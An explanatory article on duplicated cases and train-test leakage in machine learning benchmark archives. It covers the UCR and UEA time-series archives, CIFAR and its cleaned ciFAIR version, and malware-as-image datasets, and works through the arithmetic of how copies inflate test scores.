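# Duplicated datasets and train-test leakage in machine learning benchmark archives

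## What a benchmark archive is and what a test score is meant to show

A benchmark archive is a public collection of datasets on which many machine learning papers compare their methods. Most of these datasets come already divided into a training set and a test set. Researchers fit a model to the training set, score it on the test set, and take a better score as a sign of a better method. That inference depends on the test cases being new to the model, and often they are not. Some test sets contain copies of training cases, and some archives hold several datasets cut from the same recordings. Hundreds of papers may report results on the same test cases, so authors can keep whatever happens to score well on them. Some recent models were also pretrained on whole archives. *Leakage* is any route by which information about the test cases reaches a model before it is scored.

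### Accuracy and forecast error

In a classification task, each case is an input with a label, such as a second or so of heart signal marked normal or abnormal. The model receives inputs and labels in training but only inputs in testing, and its *accuracy* is the share of test cases it labels correctly. One very simple classifier, the one-nearest-neighbour rule, compares a test case with every training case and copies the label of the closest one. For time series (values recorded in order, usually over time), "closest" can mean the smallest Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared point-by-point differences between two series.

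Forecasting has no labels. The model receives a series up to some point and predicts the next $h$ values, and the score measures how far off it was. The mean absolute error averages the sizes of the misses; the root mean squared error squares them first, so that large misses weigh more. Both come in the units of the series, which makes it hard to average them over cash withdrawals and river flows. Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues (2021), in *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive*, therefore also report the mean absolute scaled error:

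$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{k=M+1}^{M+h} |F_k - Y_k|}{\frac{1}{M-S}\sum_{k=S+1}^{M} |Y_k - Y_{k-S}|}$$

Here $F_k$ is the forecast, $Y_k$ the true value, $M$ the length of the training part and $S$ the length of the seasonal cycle, such as 7 for daily data with a weekly pattern. The denominator is the average error, over the training part, of a naive rule that repeats the value from one cycle earlier. A result below 1 means the model's average forecast error was smaller than this. On 111 series of daily withdrawals from British cash machines, simple exponential smoothing (a weighted average of past values) averaged 1.52, and a version that can also model trend and season averaged 0.87.

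### Why the test cases have to be independent

Suppose a classifier would label a share $a$ of all the cases in some population correctly. If the $n$ test cases are random draws from that population, made independently of each other and of the training set, then the test accuracy equals $a$ on average, with a standard error of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. For a true accuracy of 80% and a test set of 30 cases, that is about 7 percentage points. With 8,236 test cases it is under half a point. (Both sizes are real: they belong to datasets of beef spectra and of star brightness in the same archive.)

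Adding test cases shrinks this random error but does not remove dependence on the training set. If a test case has an exact copy in the training set, the one-nearest-neighbour rule finds the copy at distance zero and returns its label, which is correct whenever the two labels agree. That success is not evidence of how the rule would do on a case without a copy. *Inflation* is the reported score minus the score the same method would get on test cases independent of its training data. Inflation would leave the ranking of methods unchanged if every method gained the same amount. But some methods memorise more than others, so there is no general reason to expect equal gains, and researchers have to measure the effect on rankings separately.

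Dependence among the test cases causes a different problem, because it makes the score less certain than the number of cases suggests. A thousand heartbeats from ten patients are evidence about only ten patients, so the formula with $n = 1000$ badly understates the uncertainty about how the model would perform on an eleventh.

Which population the test cases should come from depends on how the model will be used. A device that one patient wears needs to work on that patient's later heartbeats, so it is fine, even necessary, for the patient to appear in the training data. A screening tool has to work on new patients. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 200 heartbeats in ECG200, a widely used dataset, come from one recording of one patient. A score on ECG200 therefore cannot show how well a model would work for either use, because the test data include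 neither a new patient nor a new recording of the same patient.

Two datasets made from one small study show how the choice of split changes what a test score measures. Four people wearing a smartwatch performed six gestures in two sessions a few days apart. In GesturePebbleZ1, the first session is the training set and the second is the test set, so the same people appear in both. In GesturePebbleZ2, two people supply the training set and the other two supply the test set. In *The UCR Time Series Archive*, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) expected the version with unfamiliar people to be harder, and their baseline results showed that it was. Both splits are valid, but it would be a mistake to quote the Z1 score as accuracy for new wearers.

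That slip matters more in medicine. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) traced 305 test images in a collection of brain scans back to a source that identifies the patients. Of those, 296 came from patients who also had images in the training set. Accuracy on these images almost entirely measures performance on patients seen in training, which is seldom what a hospital would want to know.

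Some dataset makers guard against this. One dataset for detecting counterfeit whisky has four classes, which are alcohol levels between 35% and 45%. Its makers put each of the twenty bottle types in either the training set or the test set, but not both, because a classifier could otherwise have learned to recognise the bottle instead of the alcohol level.

### How the archives came about

The oldest archive discussed here is the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a general collection that David Aha set up as a file server in 1987 while he was a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine. In an interview with UCI (2019), Aha recalled wanting a place where researchers could share datasets and their descriptions. He waited to publicise it until it had at least 25 datasets.

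Time series research had no shared archive for years. Dau and colleagues recount that in the field's first decade, the vast majority of papers tested on a single artificial dataset of their authors' own making, so readers could not tell whether one method beat another. In 2002, Eamonn Keogh, who had also served as a librarian of the UCI repository, and a colleague created the UCR archive, named after the University of California, Riverside. It began with 16 datasets, grew piecemeal to 45, and then expanded to 85 in 2015 and 128 in 2018. Each series in it is a single sequence of values. In 2018, the University of East Anglia released the UEA archive of 30 datasets for problems with several simultaneous channels, such as the electrodes of a brain recording. *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues, 2026) has since expanded that archive to 133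 datasets and renamed it.

Two other collections come up repeatedly. OpenML is a platform for sharing datasets. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) notes that it also counts how often people download each dataset and use it in experiments. The 2021 Monash archive is for forecasting and contains 20 datasets of related time series and 6 very long single time series.

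The UCR archive has provided one fixed train/test split per dataset since its first release, and critics have attacked that choice ever since. Its curators defend it because it makes results exactly reproducible. If everyone drew their own random splits, a slightly lower score from a second laboratory could come from an unlucky split or a bug, and nobody would know which. With one split and a deterministic method such as the one-nearest-neighbour rule, two laboratories should get the same number, and any difference needs an explanation. Dau and colleagues describe a researcher whose results differed from theirs by as much as 6% on some datasets because one side had stored the data to six decimal places and the other to eight. On small test sets, that rounding was enough to change the classification of a case or so.

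Sharing many datasets also reveals weak ideas that would look good on a few selected ones. To show this, the same curators made up a "novel" distance measure and presented a table in which it beat Euclidean distance on all 20 of the UCR datasets listed. The measure was Euclidean distance with the first quarter of every series removed. Across all 85 datasets then in the archive, it was more accurate by at least one percentage point on 19 and tied or did worse on the other 66. On one dataset of medical images, its accuracy was 23 percentage points lower.

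Shared benchmark archives were a real advance over papers that tested on their own data, but a flaw in one shared file now affects every paper that uses it. In the 2015 expansion, the curators accidentally swapped the training and test sets of fourteen datasets, and they swapped them back in 2018. A score from those years on FordA, one of the fourteen, may come from either arrangement.

### Where independence can fail

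The most direct failure occurs when the training and test sets of one split are not independent. An *exact duplicate* is a pair of cases whose values are identical when the model receives them. Processing can create such pairs. Curators often rescale every series to the same mean and spread, which makes two recordings identical if they differed only in those respects. A *near-duplicate* pair differs slightly or by a simple change such as cropping, scaling or resampling. A *shared source* is a person, device, recording or specimen that supplies cases to both sets, as with the brain scans. These problems are common enough that Swelam and colleagues judged 41 of the 128 UCR test sets not independent of their training sets.

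Independence can also fail between datasets. The UCR archive contains three datasets from one experiment on 52 pigs, covering airway pressure, arterial pressure and central venous pressure. Datasets made from the same original data form a *source family*. The usual way to compare two classifiers across an archive is to take the difference in their accuracies on each dataset and run a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences favor one classifier more than chance would explain. The test treats each dataset as separate evidence, so a method that happens to suit the data from those pigs may get three wins for the same reason. The *effective number of datasets* is the number of independent datasets that would provide as much evidence as the related ones. The Monash archive may have the same problem, because Godahewa and colleagues derived 50 datasets from their 26 originals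 by changing the time step or filling in missing values.

A third weak point is *adaptive overfitting*, the gain in test score that comes from choosing methods by their results on the same test set. It can happen even when the archive has no duplicates. The formula for the standard error applies to a model that researchers chose before seeing its test results. If they try twenty variants and publish the one with the best test score, part of that score is luck. The same thing happens more slowly across papers, as a field builds on the published methods that scored well. Middlehurst and colleagues counted 54 new algorithms tested on the UEA archive in 2025.

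The newest form of leakage occurs between a benchmark archive and a model's pretraining data. A *time series foundation model* is a forecasting model that is pretrained on many series and then applied to new ones without further fitting. *Direct leakage* means that the pretraining data included a benchmark series or example, while *indirect leakage* means that they included correlated series from the same period but not the benchmark data itself. Suppose a benchmark tests forecasts of a city's electricity demand during a cold week in January, and the pretraining data include a neighbouring city's demand in that same week. The model has then learned something about the answer, even though the benchmark's own split keeps past and future strictly apart.

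### Leakage across the sciences

The best-known attempt to gauge the extent of the problem concerns research that uses machine learning to make claims about the world, in fields from medicine to political science. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 reviews in which researchers had looked for errors in their own fields. Every one of the reviews reported leakage, and together they covered 294 affected papers in 17 fields. (The preprint, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had put the number at 329.)

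They sort leakage into eight types under three headings. The first, a lack of clean separation between training and test data, includes duplicates and errors such as filling in missing values before splitting the data. The second covers inputs the model should not have, such as the use of blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure, so their definition of leakage includes more than information about the test cases. The third, a test set that does not represent the population the claim is about, includes patients who appear in both training and test data. However, they do not count dependence between training and test samples as leakage if the claim concerns a population with the same dependence, as in the earlier example of a single patient's heartbeats.

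Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars with shared code and data, and found errors in four. These were the only four that claimed a clear advantage for complex models over logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. When the errors were corrected, the advantage almost disappeared. The errors came from mishandled missing values and from inputs that stood in for the outcome, not from duplicates.

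*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Princeton's extended online version of the list, counted 648 affected papers from 41 reviews in 30 fields at its last update in May 2024. Only four entries, in autism diagnosis, toxicology, radiology and dermatology, mention duplicates. They cover 22 papers, some of which may have had other faults instead. Eleven entries, covering 296 papers, mention dependence between training and test sets. More than half of those papers come from a single review of studies that predict court decisions and other legal matters.

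This does not show that duplicates are rare. Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound, partly because most of the reviewers read the papers without checking the code or data, and a duplicate is hard to spot without opening the data. Their survey also excludes research that aims to improve machine learning methods themselves, the kind that archives such as UCR and Monash serve.

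## Copies of test images in the training set

Copies are easiest to study in image collections, because a person can compare two pictures and decide whether one is a copy of the other. They are also common there, because many dataset makers collect pictures through web searches, which can return the same photograph under several names and in several sizes. If the makers then split the files at random, some photographs end up in both the training set and the test set.

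### How much copies can add to a score

Suppose a share $p$ of the test cases have a copy in the training set. Write $A_{\text{dup}}$ for the model's accuracy on those cases and $A_{\text{new}}$ for its accuracy on the rest. The reported accuracy is a weighted average:

$$A = p\,A_{\text{dup}} + (1-p)\,A_{\text{new}}$$

Subtracting $A_{\text{new}}$ from both sides gives the excess over the accuracy on new cases:

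$$A - A_{\text{new}} = p\,(A_{\text{dup}} - A_{\text{new}})$$

A large excess therefore requires both many copies and a model that does much better on them, as happened with one collection of retail product photographs scraped from the web. According to *Scoring, Not Learning* (2026), a random split of the filenames left 60.5% of the test images with a pixel-identical copy in the training set. A neural network labelled 43.8% of these correctly, but only 28.7% of the others. Its overall accuracy was therefore 37.8%, about 9 percentage points higher than on the images without a copy.

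The effect can be tiny when there are fewer copies and the model is more accurate. *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026) reports that 94 of the 1,612 test images in AQUA20, a set of underwater photographs, had a copy or near-copy in the training set. Two evaluations gave accuracies of 91.4% and 91.8%, and excluding those images from the scoring lowered each by 0.3 points.

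Copies can raise a model's test accuracy by at most $p\,(1 - A_{\text{new}})$, the share of copies times the error rate on new cases, because accuracy on copies cannot exceed 100%. A model that gets 96% of new cases right can gain at most 0.4 points from a test set with 10% copies.

Some test sets contain far more copies than that. In the collection of brain scans mentioned earlier, *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* counted 569 test images out of 1,600 (35.6%) with a near-duplicate in training. The most extreme case is a set of overhead images for a public mapping competition run by AICrowd. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) found that 93% of its 60,317 validation images were also in the training set, so a model's validation score is based almost entirely on training data.

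Copies of test images in the training set can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model M, which memorises, scores 1.00 on copied images and 0.80 on new ones, while model G scores 0.90 and 0.82. If a fraction $p$ of the test images are copied, their reported accuracies are $0.80 + 0.20p$ and $0.82 + 0.08p$. G leads when $p$ is below $1/6$, but M leads above that because it gains 20 points on copied images and G gains only 8. With 30% copied, M scores 0.860 and G scores 0.844, even though G is better on new images.

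### Copied images may be easier or harder than the rest

It is tempting to read the excess as the inflation of the score. But that assumes the copied images would otherwise be about as hard as the others. Let $B$ be the accuracy the model would reach on the same copied images if it had trained without their copies. Then

$$A_{\text{dup}} - A_{\text{new}} = (A_{\text{dup}} - B) + (B - A_{\text{new}})$$

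Let $p$ be the fraction of test images that have copies in the training set, $A_{\text{dup}}$ the model's accuracy on those images, and $A_{\text{new}}$ its accuracy on the rest. Let $B$ be the accuracy it would have on the duplicated images if it had been trained without the copies. The gap between $A_{\text{dup}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ then has two parts: $A_{\text{dup}} - B$ is the effect of the copies, and $B - A_{\text{new}}$ is a difference in difficulty. If removing the copies leaves accuracy on the other images unchanged, the copies inflate overall test accuracy by $p\,(A_{\text{dup}} - B)$. $B$ can't be measured from the finished model, so the proper test is to retrain without the copies and score the same test images again.

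Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, ran a test of this kind on CLIP, a model that learns from hundreds of millions of captioned web images and can then sort pictures into classes it was never explicitly taught. On a test set of sketches, CLIP's accuracy reached 69% for sketches with a duplicate in its training data and was 35% for those with nothing similar there. They then removed every training image that was closer to a test picture than anything in ImageNet, an older and smaller training set, and retrained CLIP. Its accuracy fell only slightly. The formula helps explain the small drop, because only 3.1% of the sketches had a near-duplicate in the training data. Even if memorization had caused the whole 34-point gap, copies would have raised overall accuracy by only about one point.

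Comparing accuracy on test images that have matches in the training set with accuracy on the rest can also understate how much the matches help. For *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), researchers trained 4,000 networks on random portions of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and compared them to estimate how much each training image raised the chance of a correct answer on each test image. They then removed the training images that had a strong effect on at least one test image and retrained. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall fall from 76.1% to 73.5%. But the original networks were slightly less accurate on those 888 images than on the rest, where accuracy was about 76.4%, so comparing the two groups without retraining would have suggested that the matching training images didn't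 help.

The pairs with the strongest effects were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, but most of the other pairs only looked alike. The researchers chose these pairs because the training image helped, so removing a typical copy would probably cause a fall of less than 27 points.

In Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the test images that closely match training images may have been easy to classify. In *Training on test data*, Geier (2019) removed 5.98% of the test images because they were very similar to training images. Four simple classifiers then lost between 0.4 and 0.9 percentage points of accuracy, and their ranking did not change. Geier's scores imply that a linear classifier had labelled roughly 97% of the removed pictures correctly, and a random forest (a large set of decision trees) roughly 91%. Many of the removed pictures were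 probably plain garments that resemble many others. Memorization is a less likely main cause, because a linear classifier has little capacity to store individual pictures and the forest would be expected to gain more. This explanation is a guess, since Geier did not retrain the classifiers without the matching images.

Copies sometimes lower a score. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, matched 789 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to identical pictures in its training set. For 98.6% of them, the training copy had a different label. ResNet50, a standard network, labelled 30.2% of the 789 correctly, compared with 81.2% of the other images, so including them lowered its overall accuracy by 0.8 points. It correctly labelled all 11 images whose labels agreed. Part of this gap may again be due to difficulty, since a picture that was given two different labels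 was probably ambiguous.

### CIFAR and its cleaned version

The best-known count of copies is for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two of the most heavily used image recognition datasets. Each has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 10 classes in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100. Their makers took the images from Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million pictures that a program had gathered from image search engines.

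Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, looked for copies by training a small network on each training set and using it to turn every image into a list of numbers, so that similar images got similar lists. For each test image, they found the closest training image. One person then went through the pairs, starting with the closest, and labeled each pair as exact duplicates, near-duplicates from the same camera shot, very similar or different. The annotator stopped after labeling 20 pairs in a row as different.

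"Do We Train on Test Data? Purging CIFAR of Near-Duplicates" (Barz and Denzler, 2020) reported that 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images had duplicates. These often-quoted figures include images with a copy elsewhere in the test set. 286 CIFAR-10 test images (2.9%) and 891 CIFAR-100 test images (8.9%) had copies in the training set. Most of these copies were near-duplicates that differed in colour, position or scale, and CIFAR-10 had no exact duplicates, so a search for identical pixels would have missed nearly all of them.

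Barz and Denzler replaced all of these test images with new ones from Tiny Images, after checking each candidate by eye against its three nearest neighbours. They named the results ciFAIR-10 and ciFAIR-100. The training sets stayed as they were. They then trained six networks and scored each one on the old and new test sets:

| Network | CIFAR-10 error | ciFAIR-10 error | Rise (points) | CIFAR-100 error | ciFAIR-100 error | Rise (points) |
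|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-11 | 5.91% | 6.43% | 0.52 | 27.82% | 31.34% | 3.52 |
| ResNet-110 | 5.26% | 5.77% | 0.51 | 26.05% | 29.24% | 3.19 |
| WRN-28-10 | 3.89% | 4.25% | 0.36 | 18.95% | 21.48% | 2.53 |
| DenseNet-BC | 3.90% | 4.20% | 0.30 | 18.62% | 21.02% | 2.40 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 3.56% | 3.95% | 0.39 | 18.38% | 20.84% | 2.46 |
| PyramidNet-272-200 | 3.58% | 4.00% | 0.42 | 17.05% | 19.38% | 2.33 |

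The paper's abstract reports a drop in accuracy of "between 9% and 14%" relative to the original performance, but these percentages are increases in the error rate divided by the original error rate. For example, PyramidNet's error on CIFAR-100 rose by 2.33 points from 17.05%, a relative increase of 13.7%, while its accuracy fell from 82.95% to 80.62%. The smallest relative increase was DenseNet's 7.7% on CIFAR-10, so the range should start at 8%.

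Copies cannot explain all of this increase. If a network makes no mistakes on the copied images, replacing them with ordinary ones multiplies its error rate by $1/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of test images with a copy in the training set. That is an increase of at most 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and 11% for CIFAR-100. The measured increases were 8–12% and 12–14%, so the replacement images must have been harder than the images that stayed. For a more exact comparison, Barz and Denzler reported that ResNet-110 made no errors on the copied images in CIFAR-10 and had a 2.9% error rate on those in CIFAR-100. Replacing these images with ordinary ones would therefore raise its error rate by about 0.16 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on CIFAR-100. The measured increases were 0.51 and 3.19 points, so copies can account for most of the increase on CIFAR-100 but only about a third of the small increase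 on CIFAR-10.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) also describes new test images drawn from Tiny Images, in this case a completely new CIFAR-10 test set of about 2,000 images. Models with 93% accuracy on the old test set lost 8 to 9 points on the new one. To see whether copies of training images in the old test set explained the loss, the researchers looked for near-duplicates and found about 800, or 8% of the test images. Most models got 99% to 100% of these right. If a model with 93% accuracy overall got all of them right, its accuracy on the remaining images was 92.4%, so the copies accounted for 0.6 points of the loss.

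The six networks kept their ranking on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, WRN and DenseNet swapped places, but they had been only 0.01 percentage points apart, or one test image in 10,000. However, Barz and Denzler noted that all six networks were large enough to memorise the whole training set. They suggested that smaller networks that generalise just as well might have gone unpublished because they could not memorise the copied images. Computer Vision Group Jena set up a public leaderboard for ciFAIR that could have widened the comparison, but it still lists only the original six networks.

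Later searches found more copies, partly because they defined copies more broadly. *Datamodels* (2022) estimated which training images most affected the prediction for each CIFAR-10 test image, and showed those images to nine online annotators. For about 10% of the test images, more than half of the annotators marked at least one match. The annotators' instructions counted the same car from two angles as a match, whereas the earlier search that found 800 near-duplicates excluded changes of pose.

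A wider definition may not be the whole explanation, because copies also turned up in the cleaned test sets. *Watertight Data Splits*, a 2025 poster from Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports additional duplicates in ciFAIR-10 equal to 68% of the original 286, and in ciFAIR-100 equal to 4% of the original 891. The poster gives no new accuracy figures, but they would probably be close to the old ones, because the 482 copies now known in CIFAR-10 could lower a 4% error rate by at most about 0.2 points.

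### Malware drawn as images

CIFAR has few copies compared with datasets of malware images, where each class consists of near-copies. A program file is a sequence of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. Researchers turn the file into a picture, called a byteplot, by treating each number as a shade of grey and wrapping the sequence into rows of a fixed width. Malicious programs built from the same code base form a *family*, and their byteplots have similar textures, so an image classifier can learn to identify the family. Papers on the standard benchmarks report accuracies of 97% to 99%.

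Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, audited ten benchmarks that represent malware as images. MaleVis was the worst, with 50.6% of the images in its published test set having a copy or near-copy in the training set. In MalNet-Image, which contains more than 1.2 million images, the share was 40.7%.

Some dataset makers had tried to prevent this. The usual method is to compute a hash, a short code that changes if any byte changes, for each program file and drop files whose hashes match. But two Android apps may differ only in signing certificate and version number, so their files have different hashes even though the part converted to an image is identical. MalNet-Tiny, a smaller version of MalNet-Image, has no repeated file hashes, yet 14.9% of its test images are pixel-identical to a training image. Hashing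 the pixels catches these copies but misses near-copies. In AndroDex, another Android collection, 44.3% of test images in a random split had a copy or near-copy in the training set, and exact matching would remove only the 32.3% that were identical.

To measure the effect on accuracy, Larson and Leach reduced each group of copies and near-copies to one image, made a new split and retrained on the seven benchmarks small enough to train on repeatedly. The table gives their results for ResNet-50, with 95% intervals for the drop in accuracy. The shares of copies for MaleVis, MalNet-Tiny and Dumpware10 come from the published splits, but all the accuracies come from random splits.

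| Benchmark | Test images with a copy or near-copy in training | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, copies removed | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTIF | not measured | 63.4% | 52.9% | 10.5 ± 2.2 |
| MalNet-Tiny | 36.2% | 78.7% | 70.3% | 8.4 ± 1.9 |
| MaleVis | 50.6% | 96.4% | 90.3% | 6.1 ± 2.5 |
| Virus-MNIST | not measured | 92.3% | 87.1% | 5.3 ± 2.0 |
| AndroDex | 44.3% | 96.3% | 92.7% | 3.7 ± 1.0 |
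| Dumpware10 | 14.6% | 98.0% | 96.7% | 1.3 ± 1.4 |
| Malimg | 33% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 0.5 ± 0.6 |

Scores on five benchmarks fell by 3.7 to 10.5 points, and the drops on the other two were not significant. The AndroDex result is the least certain of the five. It became significant only with ten training runs instead of three, and two other networks, with three runs each, showed similar drops with intervals that included zero.

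A third of Malimg's test images have a copy or near-copy in the training set, but removing them barely lowers accuracy because accuracy on new images is already close to 100%. A network that classifies 99.1% of new images correctly can gain at most about 0.3 percentage points when 33% of the test images are copies. The task is so easy that a standard method without a neural network reached 98.4% on thumbnails of 32 by 32 pixels. Malimg is still not a sound benchmark, because two of its 25 families each consist of a single group of near-copies, and three families had no test images left after the clean-up.

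The smaller number of training files did not cause the drops on the other five benchmarks. Removing copies does shrink the training set (MaleVis lost 58% of its images), and networks usually do worse with less data, so Larson and Leach tested this possibility. They kept the cleaned test set fixed, removed every copy of a test image from the remaining pool, and trained on everything left, including duplicates among the training images. These training sets had 1.2 to 2.3 times as many images as the cleaned ones, but no additional distinct images. Accuracy stayed within 1.3 points of the cleaned result on all five benchmarks. On MaleVis, it was 90.6% with the extra copies and 90.3% without.

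Removing the copies also changes the mix of classes, because some families consist mostly of copies and shrink more than others. The largest class in the MaleVis test set grew from 13% to 29% of the images. Larson and Leach accounted for this in two ways. First, they computed a score that gives every class equal weight, and it fell on the same five benchmarks, by 4.3 to 15.1 points. Second, they took networks trained on the original data and compared their accuracy on test images with and without a copy in the training set, adjusting for the mix of families. The difference was 22 points on the published split of MalNet-Tiny and 16 points on that of MaleVis. Multiplying each difference by the share of copied images gives about 8 points of inflation on both, not far from the 8.4 and 6.1 points that retraining gave on random splits. The adjustment corrects only for differences between families,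 so if the heavily copied programs are also the easiest ones within their family, these figures still include some difference in difficulty.

The three networks in the audit (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16) lost similar amounts and kept their order on six of the seven benchmarks. On Malimg, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 swapped places, by margins well within the noise. Simpler methods lost much more. On the five affected benchmarks, a one-nearest-neighbour rule that compares short summaries of the images lost 17 to 34 points, and the thumbnail method lost 7 to 18. The copies had therefore made the networks' advantage over simple methods look smaller than it was. As in the example of models M and G, the copies helped some methods more than others, but here the method that depends most on close matches is one of the oldest and simplest.

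Converting data to images can create near-duplicates, as happened with MOTIF. Its makers had already removed duplicate programs, and only 2.2% of the programs had a near-duplicate when compared by the dataset's lists of measured features. Removing the near-duplicates did not lower accuracy. When Larson and Leach drew the same programs as byteplots, 19.7% had a near-duplicate, and removing the near-duplicates lowered accuracy by 10.5 points. A likely reason is that shared file headers and padding take up much of each image. Row width also affects accuracy. Networks trained on images of one width and tested on the same programs drawn at another lost 21 points on Dumpware10 and 33 on MOTIF, although the bytes were unchanged.

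Copies arguably belong in a malware test set, because new malware is often old malware with small changes, and a scanner should recognise it. Whether the drops count as inflation then depends on how many near-copies a scanner would encounter in practice. Larson and Leach have some evidence from MOTIF. They trained on programs that first appeared by January 2020 and tested on 299 that appeared over the following 16 months. Only 2.3% of the later programs had a near-copy in training, compared with 17% to 18% in random splits of the same size. Accuracy was 21% on the later programs and 45% in the random splits, although that difference also reflects changes in the malware itself. MOTIF is a small dataset, and the share of near-copies might well be different in collections of Android apps, where repackaging is common.

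## Copied series and shared recordings in the UCR and UEA archives

Copies are harder to notice among time series than among photographs, because plots of two different heartbeats look much alike. Swelam and colleagues know of no systematic check for leakage by the UCR archive's curators or data donors. In 2026 they did their own, tracing all 128 datasets to their origins. They judged that 41 test sets were not independent of the training data, and they could not find the information needed to judge another 65.

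### How the audit worked

For each dataset, the auditors tried to find the study that produced the data, how the data became a labelled task, and the rule that split the cases into training and test sets. They accepted passages from papers and documentation and properties of the data files as evidence. They also allowed their own inferences, but marked them as such.

AI agents did most of the reading. One agent followed the links from a dataset's archive page, read the source paper and drafted a record with quotations for the decisive claims. It was instructed not to fill gaps from prior knowledge. A second agent read the same references before seeing the draft, then marked each decisive claim as confirmed, misquoted, contradicted, missing from the source or left out of the draft. Two more agents (Claude Opus and GPT Astra) worked out every verdict again from the records, and another agent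 reconciled their answers. The researchers decided every case where the agents disagreed or the reconciling agent had low confidence. A verdict the agents agreed on could therefore reach the published table without a person rereading the source, but the records are public, so anyone can now check it.

To find copies, a script converted the stored values of each series to bytes and hashed them. Two series counted as duplicates if their hashes matched. The script replaced every missing value with the same marker so that two short series with identical padding could still match. This method finds only series that agree in every stored digit, so it would miss a copy that had been rescaled or rounded differently.

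Each dataset then received one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | Datasets | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | 41 | At least one test series is identical to a training series (17 datasets), or both sets draw on a source that the split should have kept apart (24 datasets) |
| Unclear | 65 | The information needed to check is missing |
| Separated | 7 | The relevant sources differ between the two sets |
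| Related periods | 7 | The sets hold different days or windows of one ongoing process, such as traffic past one detector |
| Generated | 8 | The series are artificial, and the auditors did not assess them for shared sources |

Swelam and colleagues add up the first two rows and report that 106 of the 128 datasets (82.8%) either raise a concern or cannot be checked. This is not a leakage rate, because it includes datasets that may have no leakage. The Meat dataset, for instance, is "unclear" because its source study measured each of 60 samples twice and nobody recorded whether both measurements of a sample went into the same split, though they may well have.

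The auditors call their leakage counts lower bounds, since some of the 65 unclear datasets probably share sources. But a stricter reader could count fewer than 41 concerns, because some of them are weak. Five of the 17 datasets with exact copies have only one copied test series each, in test sets of 370 to 2,850 series. In ChlorineConcentration, whose data come from a simulated water network, the concern is that training and test cases come from nearby moments of one simulation, and the auditors say that someone would still have to check how similar those cases are.

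### Series that appear in both sets

To test how much the copies matter, Swelam and colleagues used MiniRocket, a fast classifier that slides thousands of small filters along each series and trains a linear model on the results. They measured its accuracy separately on test series that have an identical copy in the training set and on the rest. Their list also includes three datasets from the UEA archive, although the verdicts above cover only UCR. The last column below is the share of copies times the difference between the two accuracies, as in the section on images.

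| Dataset | Archive | Copied test series | Accuracy on copied | Accuracy on others | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS-SF | UEA | 79 of 173 (45.7%) | 100% | 68.1% | 14.6 |
| PowerCons | UCR | 67 of 180 (37.2%) | 100% | 99.1% | 0.3 |
| Crop | UCR | 2,753 of 16,800 (16.4%) | 99.2% | 72.2% | 4.4 |
| Worms | UCR | 10 of 77 (13.0%) | 100% | 70.1% | 3.9 |
| WormsTwoClass | UCR | 10 of 77 (13.0%) | 100% | 74.6% | 3.3 |
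| Libras | UEA | 19 of 180 (10.6%) | 100% | 90.7% | 1.0 |
| EigenWorms | UEA | 7 of 131 (5.3%) | 100% | 93.5% | 0.3 |
| ElectricDevices | UCR | 208 of 7,711 (2.7%) | 36.5% | 75.2% | −1.0 |
| InlineSkate | UCR | 6 of 550 (1.1%) | 100% | 47.1% | 0.6 |
| Strawberry | UCR | 1 of 370 (0.3%) | 0% | 98.6% | −0.3 |

PEMS-SF is by far the worst case. It contains traffic records from freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area. *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* (2018) describes each series as one day of lane occupancy, measured every ten minutes by 963 sensors, and the task is to name the day of the week. MiniRocket labelled all 79 copied days correctly. It also got 64 of the other 94 right, so its overall accuracy was

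$$\frac{79 + 64}{173} = 82.7\%$$

On the days without a copy in training it was 68.1%.

Two different days are very unlikely to match in all 138,672 readings, so the files must contain some days twice. The source data cover 440 days and the files contain 440 series, which suggests that other days are missing.

These copies affect other methods' scores as well as MiniRocket's. In their paper on the enlarged UEA archive, Middlehurst and colleagues list published PEMS-SF accuracies for six methods, from 75.1% to 100%. If every method classified the copied days correctly, as MiniRocket did, then TimesNet, a neural network with a published accuracy of 84.4%, would have scored about 71% on the other days, and TapNet, another network with 75.1%, about 54%. The gap between them would be 17 points on those days, compared with 9 in the published results. HIVE-COTE 2.0, which combines several kinds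 of classifier, scored 100%, so the copies did not raise its accuracy, but they would have raised TapNet's, the lowest of the six, by about 21 points. The copies would therefore not change the ranking, but they would make HIVE-COTE 2.0's lead look smaller than it is.

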